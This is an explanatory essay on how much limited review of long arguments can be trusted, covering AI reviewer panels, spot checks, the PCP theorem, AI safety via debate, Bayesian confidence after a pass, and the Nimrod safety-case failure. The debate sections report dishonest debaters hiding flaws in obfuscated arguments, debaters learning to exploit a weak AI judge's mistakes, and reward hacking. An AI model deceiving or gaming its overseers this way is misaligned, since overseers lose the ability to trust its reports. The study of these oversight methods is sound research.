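Several models together can catch more errors than one. In Litvak's test, the systems caught a combined 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors.

All 11 systems missed the other seven errors. If they had missed errors independently of one another, all of them would have missed only about one error in 6,500, so there should have been none in a sample of 100. Three independent reviewers with the detection rates of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have missed about seven, so the other eight systems added much less assurance than their number suggests.

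All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, as well as the details of their preregistration (a plan that researchers publish before collecting data). Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but none of the systems flagged it. Every sentence left in the paper could be true, as in the earlier example of the medical report that never mentions a second trial.

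Models can also miss the same errors because none of them checks anything outside the text. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, Claude Code could download the cited astrophysics papers but never did, and it found 27% of the citation errors. Only Skepthical, which was required to open the sources, did better, finding 47%. If the first reviewer hasn't opened the sources, adding one that does will probably help more than adding several that don't.

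Each extra model also gives people more to read. Litvak's 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, but a person who spent three minutes on each would need 18 hours per paper and would still not learn about the seven omissions.

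## Can a long argument be tested by examining a small part of it?

Someone who doesn't have time to check a whole argument can check part of it thoroughly. How much this reveals depends mainly on how many flaws the argument has.

### Spot checks

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and a checker picks five at random and tests them well enough to catch any mistake. If one of the 100 steps is wrong, the chance of finding it is 5%. If 20 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 68%.

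| Wrong steps | Chance that five random steps out of 100 include a wrong one | Steps to check for a 95% chance, out of 100 | Steps to check for a 95% chance, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in the whole argument | 5% | 95 | 950 |
| 5% of the steps | 23% | 45 | 57 |
| 20% of the steps | 68% | 13 | 14 |

If a fifth of the steps are wrong, a checker needs to sample only one more step when the argument is ten times as long. A spot check is therefore a quick way to find out whether an author is generally careless, even in a very long text. But if there is only one flaw, the sample has to grow in proportion to the argument, and the checker saves almost no time.

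At the error rates found in medical journals, about seven of the 40 citations in the 10,000-word report would misreport their source, three of them seriously. A checker who opens five citations at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the seven and a 34% chance of finding at least one of the three. If the conclusion depends on a single citation, the sample has only a 12.5% chance of including it, so a checker who knows which citation that is should open it directly.

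### Rewriting a proof so that random checks work

Spot checks can miss a single flaw because a false proof can be correct everywhere else. A well-known "proof" that 2 = 1 assumes that *a* = *b*. It multiplies both sides by *a*, subtracts *b*², factorises to get (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*), divides by *a* − *b*, replaces *a* with *b* and divides by *b*. The only wrong step of the six is the division by *a* − *b*, which is zero. A reader who checked one step at random would have a one in six chance of finding the mistake, and the author could make that chance much smaller by adding a thousand correct lines.

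*Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, a review by the computer scientist Madhu Sudan, explains that this is a weakness of how people write proofs, not of logic itself. According to the PCP theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, an author can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of its bits (0s and 1s), chosen at random, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correctly formatted proof of a true claim. If the claim is false, the checker has a good chance of finding a contradiction whatever the author wrote, and repeating the test raises that chance.

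The rewriting begins by turning the proof into a string of bits and a list of conditions, each involving three of the bits. If the claim is false, no string satisfies all the conditions. But as *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* points out, it is always easy to write a string that breaks only one. With a million conditions, a checker would have to test 990,000 to have a 99% chance of finding the broken one. The PCP encoding produces a different list, in which every string for a false claim breaks at least a fixed share of the conditions. If that share were 10%, a checker could test 44 random conditions, reading at most 132 bits, and have a 99% chance of finding a broken one, however long the list was.

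A small example shows how an encoding can spread out an error. Suppose an author wants to record the numbers 3 and 5. The author draws the straight line that has height 3 at position 1 and height 5 at position 2, and records its height at positions 1 to 100. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives a different line, which meets the old one only at position 1, so 99 of the 100 recorded heights change. Early proofs of the theorem used curves in a similar way. They also needed a way to test whether the recorded values fit together. This is a harder problem, because a checker has no correct copy to compare them with.

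Several papers reduced the number of bits that must be read. *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, by Arora and Safra, made it grow more slowly than the logarithm of the size of the claim, and later work made it constant.

The theorem requires the claim to be in a formal language, which rules out most expert prose, as it does for a proof assistant. The author also has to encode a complete proof in the special format. The encoded proof would be unreadable, so people could become convinced that a claim was true without learning why. Authors could meet these conditions in formal mathematics, but a proof assistant can already check every step there. A PCP could save computer time, though somebody would still have to read the formal statement.

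### Debate between AI systems

A random sample will probably miss a single flaw, but an opponent who knows where the flaw is can point to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using such opponents to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge. Two systems, both trained to win, would take turns making short statements about a question, and a person would decide which gave the most true and useful information.

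Suppose one system, Alice, presents a calculation with 1,024 steps, and another, Bob, says the result is wrong. Alice states the value after step 512. If Bob disputes that value, the debate moves to the first half of the calculation, and if he accepts it, to the second half. Alice then states the value in the middle of that half, and so on. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only one step remains, and a person checks it. A calculation with a million steps would take 20 rounds.

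*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a judge has to read. In one version, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the position Bob points to, the result of that step, and the two values that went into it. The total is 13 bits for 1,024 steps and 23 bits for a million, since doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

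This growth is far slower than that of a full check, which takes at least twice as long when the argument's length doubles. But the judge saves time only because Bob searches for the flaw, and the calculation assumes debaters of unlimited ability who can always find it. The number of bits is also a poor guide to the hours needed, because each step in this model is an elementary operation that a judge can check at a glance, whereas one step of a research proof can take an expert days.

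### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates between people about physics questions. They reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which, because knowing would help to find the factors. The dishonest debater can then split the disputed range again. If only one half is false each time, an honest debater who guesses for ten rounds will end at a false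 claim about once in 1,024 attempts.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since a judge could see that testing for primes is easier than finding factors. They found honest and obfuscated physics arguments harder to tell apart. Every step the judge examines is right in an honest argument, and almost every step is right in an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater says the remaining risk is small and the other says there must be a flaw somewhere.

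They conclude that a judge may be able to trust a long argument only if random checks would have worked anyway. Either the argument is short enough for the debaters to search, or it is robust enough to be correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

Honest experts face this problem too. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument for it that a layperson can check in a reasonable time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, whose short calculations can become too long to write out when every step has to be clear to a person.

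### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly.

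Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither system knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Alice's score is the gap in percentage points between that probability and the truth, and it is negative if Alice names the wrong direction. If Alice picks at random and says 90% is too low, Alice gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time. An argument whose flaw neither system can locate therefore gains Alice no points on average.

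Bob can also assign low probabilities to the steps of a sound argument, so to win with a true claim, Alice needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that most do, a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. But in a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certainty that at least one is wrong. The protocol rejects true claims for which Alice can find only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false claims.

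The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

The theorem's history shows how long an error can last in a proof. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and joined the corrected paper as co-authors. It is dated July 2026, about a year after the first version.

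*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Li, Xun and colleagues in October 2026, gives a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. Bob either picks a subclaim to dispute or shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. The paper's example also shows when an ordinary spot check works. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, or roughly one in four. Checking ten of them at random gives a 96% chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50.

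The saving is greater when each subclaim rests on further subclaims. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims, and this continues for three levels, there are 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. If each level has as much slack as the two-thirds majority, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of leading the judge to a false claim. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would give a 95% chance of catching Alice.

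Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the debaters can only query human judgement as a black box. The method saves no work over checking the whole chain when every step is essential. To reduce the checking, an author would have to find a more robust argument for the same conclusion, or the debaters would have to know something about where errors are likely to be.

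### Experiments with human judges

Debate has helped people most when the debaters could quote from a document that the judge had not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. With AI debaters, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question. The debaters could use quotations that software had confirmed were in the story, so judges could settle some disputes without reading it.

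The results are weaker when debaters have no such document. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. At 238 words per minute, a judge could read the whole debate in about two and a half minutes.

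| What the judges saw or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, decided by a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, decided by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate corrected many false beliefs, but the judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate alone, which is too few to show that 57.6% accuracy is better than guessing. Across the debate conditions, judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, which would still be low for someone who needs to rely on a verdict, and only 28% of judgements met that threshold.

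How a debate is presented can matter as much as its content. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in sessions planned to take 15 minutes. The judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the right suspect spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Changes in rhetorical style moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. People who were already better at the task may have been more likely to look at the evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to do so would help.

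If a weaker AI model could judge the debates, people would save even more time. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate. When the researchers gave the models no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests weaker AI judges on questions with verifiable answers and, as its title suggests, is more favourable to debate.

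These experiments measure how well people judge short exchanges. They don't test the halving argument, which is about whether a person can settle a dispute over 1,024 steps by looking at one. Barnes and Christiano ran the closest test with people, in which debaters did narrow their disputes round by round, and discovered the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Writing that is easier to check

In both kinds of debate, somebody has to break an argument into parts that a person can judge separately. An author can do this while writing.

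The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a format for mathematical proofs in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). The top level of a proof is a short list of numbered steps. Each step has its own proof, made of smaller numbered steps, and the author keeps dividing steps until the remaining ones are obvious. Each step also lists the earlier steps and assumptions it uses, so a reader doesn't have to search for them.

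If a proof has 1,024 of the smallest steps, grouped in fours, it has five levels. A reader can check the top level by asking whether its four steps together imply the theorem, and can follow one doubtful step down to the lowest level by reading 20 steps in total. But a complete check is no shorter than reading the 1,024 smallest steps, because the five levels contain 1,364 steps combined. A reader who follows the wrong branch will also miss the flaw.

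Lamport gives evidence that the structured format helps authors find their own mistakes. He once expanded a half-page textbook proof for a class and wrote five pages before realising that the proof was wrong. When he and Martín Abadi rewrote their own conventional proofs in the structured format, they found serious mistakes in almost all of them, although the theorems were true. Lamport did not time readers, so these cases don't show how much checking time the format saves.

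Ma proposes something similar for research outside mathematics. Authors would publish a paper alongside what Ma calls a blueprint, a diagram of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions whose links show which items support or contradict others. In a blueprint of the earlier drug report, the claim that the drug would save 200 lives a year would link to the trial's death rates and to the assumptions that the trial lasted a year and that the new patients resemble those in the trial. None of these supports the claim alone, so the author would connect them through a shared item that explains how they combine. A checker could go straight to the assumption about the trial's length, which is easy to miss in the report's sentence.

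Different people can check different parts of a blueprint, and a reviewer can attach an objection to the claim it concerns. Software can also flag some gaps, such as a claim marked as supported with no support linked to it, but it can't determine whether the author has divided the argument sensibly. An author can still put all the difficulty into one vague box, and a dishonest author can invent a plausible diagram as easily as plausible prose. Ma has built a prototype but has not yet timed people using it.

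AI developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a larger model's solutions were correct. In some rounds they rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that it accepted.

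The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging solutions from the model trained to be helpful, while solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder to judge. However, the model trained for checkability solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. The problems were short and had known answers, which made it possible to score the verifier.

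Later work has mostly used AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved the debaters' mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

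## How much confidence does a limited review justify?

Suppose somebody reviews the 10,000-word report for two hours and finds nothing seriously wrong. The report is now more likely to be sound, but how much more likely depends on how many flawed reports would have passed the same review. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

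### The value of a pass

Let *p* be the chance, before the review, that a report has a serious flaw. Let *D* be the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate for serious flaws, both per document.

Take 100 reports, 30 of them flawed, and a reviewer with a detection rate of 30% who never raises a false alarm. The reviewer stops nine of the flawed reports and passes the other 21, along with all 70 sound ones. Of the 91 reports that pass, 21 are flawed, or 23%. In general, a share *p*(1 − *D*) of all reports are flawed and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) are sound and pass, so the chance of a flaw after a pass is

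*p*(1 − *D*) / [*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)].

The table gives this chance when there are no false alarms.

| Chance of a serious flaw before the review | After a pass, if *D* = 5% | After a pass, if *D* = 30% | After a pass, if *D* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 29% | 23% | 4% |
| 60% | 59% | 51% | 13% |

The starting figure of a 30% chance that the report is flawed is only an illustration, but it is close to the 26% chance that a 30-step argument contains an error if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. The *BMJ* referees caught about 30% of major errors. If a flawed report has just one serious flaw, a pass from such a referee lowers the chance that the report is flawed from 30% to 23%. The reader already had most of their confidence before such a weak review, and the change would rarely affect a decision.

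The detection rate would have to be 97.6% to bring the chance of a flaw down from 30% to 1%. Under the search model, reaching that rate for a single flaw would take about 19 hours at the pace of the untrained *BMJ* reviewers, and the model probably underestimates the time needed for long reviews.

False alarms make a pass less informative. A reviewer who rejects 30% of reports whether or not they are flawed has *D* = *F* = 30%, and passes 21 flawed reports and 49 sound ones. The share of flawed reports is still 30%, so the review provided no information. With *D* at 30% and *F* at 10%, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw to 25%, while a reported flaw raises it to 56%, so reviewers who miss many flaws can still provide useful evidence when they report one.

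### Rates per error and rates per document

Most experiments with seeded errors report a rate per error, which can't go straight into the formula. In the *BMJ* trial, untrained reviewers found 24% of the major errors in the second paper, but 76% of the reviewers recommended rejecting it, because it had nine such errors. Entering 76% as *D* gives a 9% chance that a report has a flaw after passing review, and entering 24% gives 25%. The 25% estimate is better for a report that would have only one serious flaw if it had any.

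Readers don't know how many flaws a flawed report has. Suppose half of the flawed reports have one serious flaw, half have three, and the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each flaw independently. The reviewer then detects 30% of the first group and 66% of the second, or 48% overall, and a report that passes still has an 18% chance of being flawed. Two-thirds of the flawed reports that pass have a single flaw, because the reviewer is more likely to catch reports with several.

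The chance that a limited review catches an error also depends on the kind of error. Lijo planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had an AI model check them with one to nine lookups per brief. The model caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, which left a duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of each other kind. A detection rate measured on the conspicuous kind would overstate how much confidence a pass justifies.

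### Several reviewers

If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of catching a flaw and miss flaws independently, all three miss a given flaw 34% of the time (0.7³). If the chance of a flaw was 30% before review, a pass from all three lowers it to 13%. If they all miss the same flaws, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and the chance stays at 23%, as it was after the first reviewer's pass.

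Reviewers who never speak to one another can still miss the same flaws. Suppose half of all serious flaws require knowledge that none of the reviewers has, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching any given flaw in the other half. Each reviewer's overall detection rate is still 30%, but after three reviewers pass the report, the chance that it contains a serious flaw is now 19%. However many such reviewers pass it, that chance never falls below about 18%.

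Researchers have measured this overlap in panels of AI judges. A common formula converts *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* into an equivalent number of independent judges, *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

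When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, but Kohli estimates that the difficulty of the questions explains at most about a seventh of the panel's overall shortfall on this test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Using different models helps a little, because they typically shared fewer errors than two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

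Access to evidence seems to help much more. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on factual claims with an altered number or name. When a number was altered, all three models accepted the same false claim about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When a name was altered, they did so 18 times as often. When the models also received a trusted reference for each claim, they never all accepted a false one. This was a best case, because the researchers supplied references they knew to be right. With references retrieved by software, the models still accepted fewer false claims but also rejected more true ones.

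### When an argument concludes that a risk is tiny

A small chance of a flaw can matter more than everything else in a report if the report concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose it puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

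P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the report's figure had been 10%, the same correction would have changed it only to 9.99%.

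Even when an argument makes its conclusion nearly certain, readers should allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone with no other information should be much less sure than that, because the model may be wrong.

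Engineers who certify software use a similar formula. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014), more assurance work can be understood as raising the probability that a program has no faults. A program without faults can't fail because of one, so the chance of failure is the chance that the program has faults multiplied by the chance that a faulty program fails.

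*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes probabilities within an argument from probabilities assigned to it from outside. It reports that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby advise putting probabilities inside the argument where possible, partly because the outside methods treat all arguments alike. This can't remove the problem completely, because an argument that allowed for its own failure would need a further argument to justify doing so.

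### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues start with retraction rates, which they treat as a lower bound on the share of papers that are seriously wrong, because not every such paper is retracted. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Other researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

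Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete. He estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Ord and colleagues illustrate calculation errors with hospitals, where staff get 1% to 2% of doses wrong although lives depend on them. They think one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessors.

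Their main examples are particle colliders. One assessment of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the chance that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument did have a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe an Earth that had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed the flaw, but their conclusion was right, and the risk was even lower than they had said.

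### Objections to the estimate

The chance of a flaw depends heavily on which other papers the argument is compared with. Retractions surely undercount serious flaws. *On fatally flawed valueless papers that journals refuse to retract* (2021) cites a 1994 paper on hidden codes in the Bible and a 2011 paper on extrasensory perception, which the journals did not retract even after other researchers had refuted them. On the other hand, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article about the Large Hadron Collider, says that CERN, which runs the collider, could reasonably object that experts had scrutinised its safety paper more than the average biomedical paper.

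*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses a much higher figure, citing Ord and colleagues for the claim that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *BMJ* has flawed statistics. Ord and colleagues wrote that 11% of statistical results, not articles, were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors, so the citation is a quotation error. Most such slips wouldn't change a paper's conclusion. One in ten is more than 1,000 times the raw retraction rate.

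A scientist might also reply that anyone who suspects a mistake should point it out. *The Black Hole Case* accepts this in a debate between scientists, but not when someone is using the argument to justify a dangerous action. *Advancing Certainty*, a blog post, goes further, saying that doubts about a model need reasons too, and that Kelvin's mistake is poor evidence about later science, which has learned from it. That demand is fair, and the reviewer experiments help to meet it. If referees miss two-thirds of the major errors planted in a paper, their approval is only weak evidence that a paper has no major errors.

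The weakest part of the estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. One commenter on *Advancing Certainty* points out that a mistake in calculating the odds of a lottery doesn't make a ticket likely to win. A person whose calculation fails should go back to what they would have believed without it. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They see no grounds for assuming a figure that low without a substantive argument. Someone who thought the danger far-fetched before reading any safety report might start at one in a million, and would find the risk acceptable. Much of the disagreement is about this number, and checking the report further can't settle it.

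Ord and colleagues accept that their argument may be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the overall chance to about one in ten million. They also say that independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. The LHC's safety paper contains three arguments: small black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. As with reviewers, how much this reduces the risk depends on whether the same mistake could defeat all three.

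### What it takes to justify skipping checks

Someone who receives many reports from one source, such as a consulting firm or an AI model, may want to stop checking them. They first need evidence that the share of reports with serious flaws is below some acceptable level *q*. If the true share is *q*, the chance that *n* audited reports are all sound is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. If about 3/*q* reports are audited and all are sound, the reader can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below *q*. When *q* is 1%, this takes about 300 audits.

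| Acceptable share of flawed reports | Clean audits needed | Time at 15 hours 32 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 450 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 4,644 hours, or 2.3 working years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 46,522 hours, or 23 working years |

The times are based on the earlier estimate for a person who checks the 10,000-word report's citations and calculations and has to find everything. They don't include time for checking the steps of the argument.

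In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications from keyhole surgery. Sixty operations without an injury are consistent with an injury rate of up to 5%. If a checker opens five of a report's 40 citations at random and all five are right, as many as 17 of the 40 could still be wrong at the same level of confidence.

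The rule assumes that the audits find every flaw. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who finds no events should first ask how thorough the detection methods were. If an audit catches only 30% of flawed reports, the number of clean audits needed to put the rate of flawed reports below 1% rises from 300 to about 1,000. The rule also assumes that the audited reports are independent. In Lijo's experiment, 140 briefs by an AI model contained no natural errors, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo calls it generous to count them separately. If they amounted to 20 independent tests, the limit would be 14%.

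A good source can easily fail the test. If 0.5% of a firm's reports are flawed, which is half the acceptable level, the chance that 300 in a row are sound is 22%. If the audit finds one flawed report, the number of audits needed to show that the rate is below 1% rises from 300 to about 470.

A checker who already knows something about the source can use Bayes' rule here too. After ten clean audits, the 95% upper limit on the share of flawed reports is 26%, but that is not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits to be cautious can lead to bad decisions, and recommends including all the available information. The estimate then depends on the starting assumption. Two standard ways of representing complete ignorance give expected shares of 8% and 5% after the same ten audits. A long record of similar work would justify a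 firmer estimate if the source and the kind of report have stayed the same. When an AI developer replaces its model, the old audits may be weak evidence about the new one.

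## When does a review add confidence without adding checking?

How much an argument's passing a review should reassure readers depends on the review's detection rate, which they usually have to guess. A review adds confidence without adding checking when readers overestimate that rate.

If a report has a 30% chance of a serious flaw and a reader believes the reviewer catches 90% of flawed reports, then by Bayes' rule a pass should lower the reader's estimate to 4%. If the reviewer actually catches only 5%, the chance of a flaw is still 29%, so the reader's estimate falls by 26 percentage points when the review justifies a drop of only one.

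A review can add confidence without adding checking even when everyone is honest. The reviewer may have checked less than the reader assumes, or may have done what the client asked for under a name that the reader misunderstands. The harm is greater if other people decide not to check the argument because it passed review, since one of them might have found the flaw.

### Signing without reading

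On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed, most likely during air-to-air refuelling, and a hot pipe ignited it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why nobody had dealt with the danger.

Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence obtained a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. A safety case is a document that identifies a system's hazards and argues, with evidence, that they are under control. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. The ministry's Nimrod project team finished it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Someone who knew only this would have thought the manufacturer's work had been checked twice.

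According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports, which broke the relevant regulations. The person QinetiQ sent to the critical handover meeting had not been adequately briefed. The project team, which was responsible for the other check, also signed off the work without reading the reports carefully.

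BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including the hot pipe, listed as Hazard H73. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team later rated H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ could not have detected any errors in the reports it hadn't opened before signing. But the safety case must have looked thorough from outside. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that the safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, and that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

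Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He was judging the whole process, and we can't tell whether QinetiQ would have caught the problem by reading the reports. We also can't tell how often people sign without reading from one case that came to light through a disaster.

Other cases suggest that the problem was wider. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose food safety plan gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat. The officers who inspected the business did not notice this before its meat caused an outbreak.

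### Limited and reasonable assurance

A reviewer can also do everything the client asked for and still leave readers overconfident. Many companies pay accountants to examine their published figures, such as those for carbon emissions, at one of two levels. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion that the figures are right "in all material respects", meaning that any remaining errors are too small to affect a reader's decisions. For limited assurance, the accountant mostly questions staff and looks for figures that seem out of line, and examines fewer of the underlying records. The accountant then typically reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error.

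An accountant who had looked at nothing could truthfully write that sentence. Professional standards require much more than that, but readers can't tell from the sentence how much more. *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (Sheldon, 2016) describes hybrid reports that give reasonable assurance on some disclosures and limited assurance on others. Readers of these reports also have to notice which level applies to the figure they care about.

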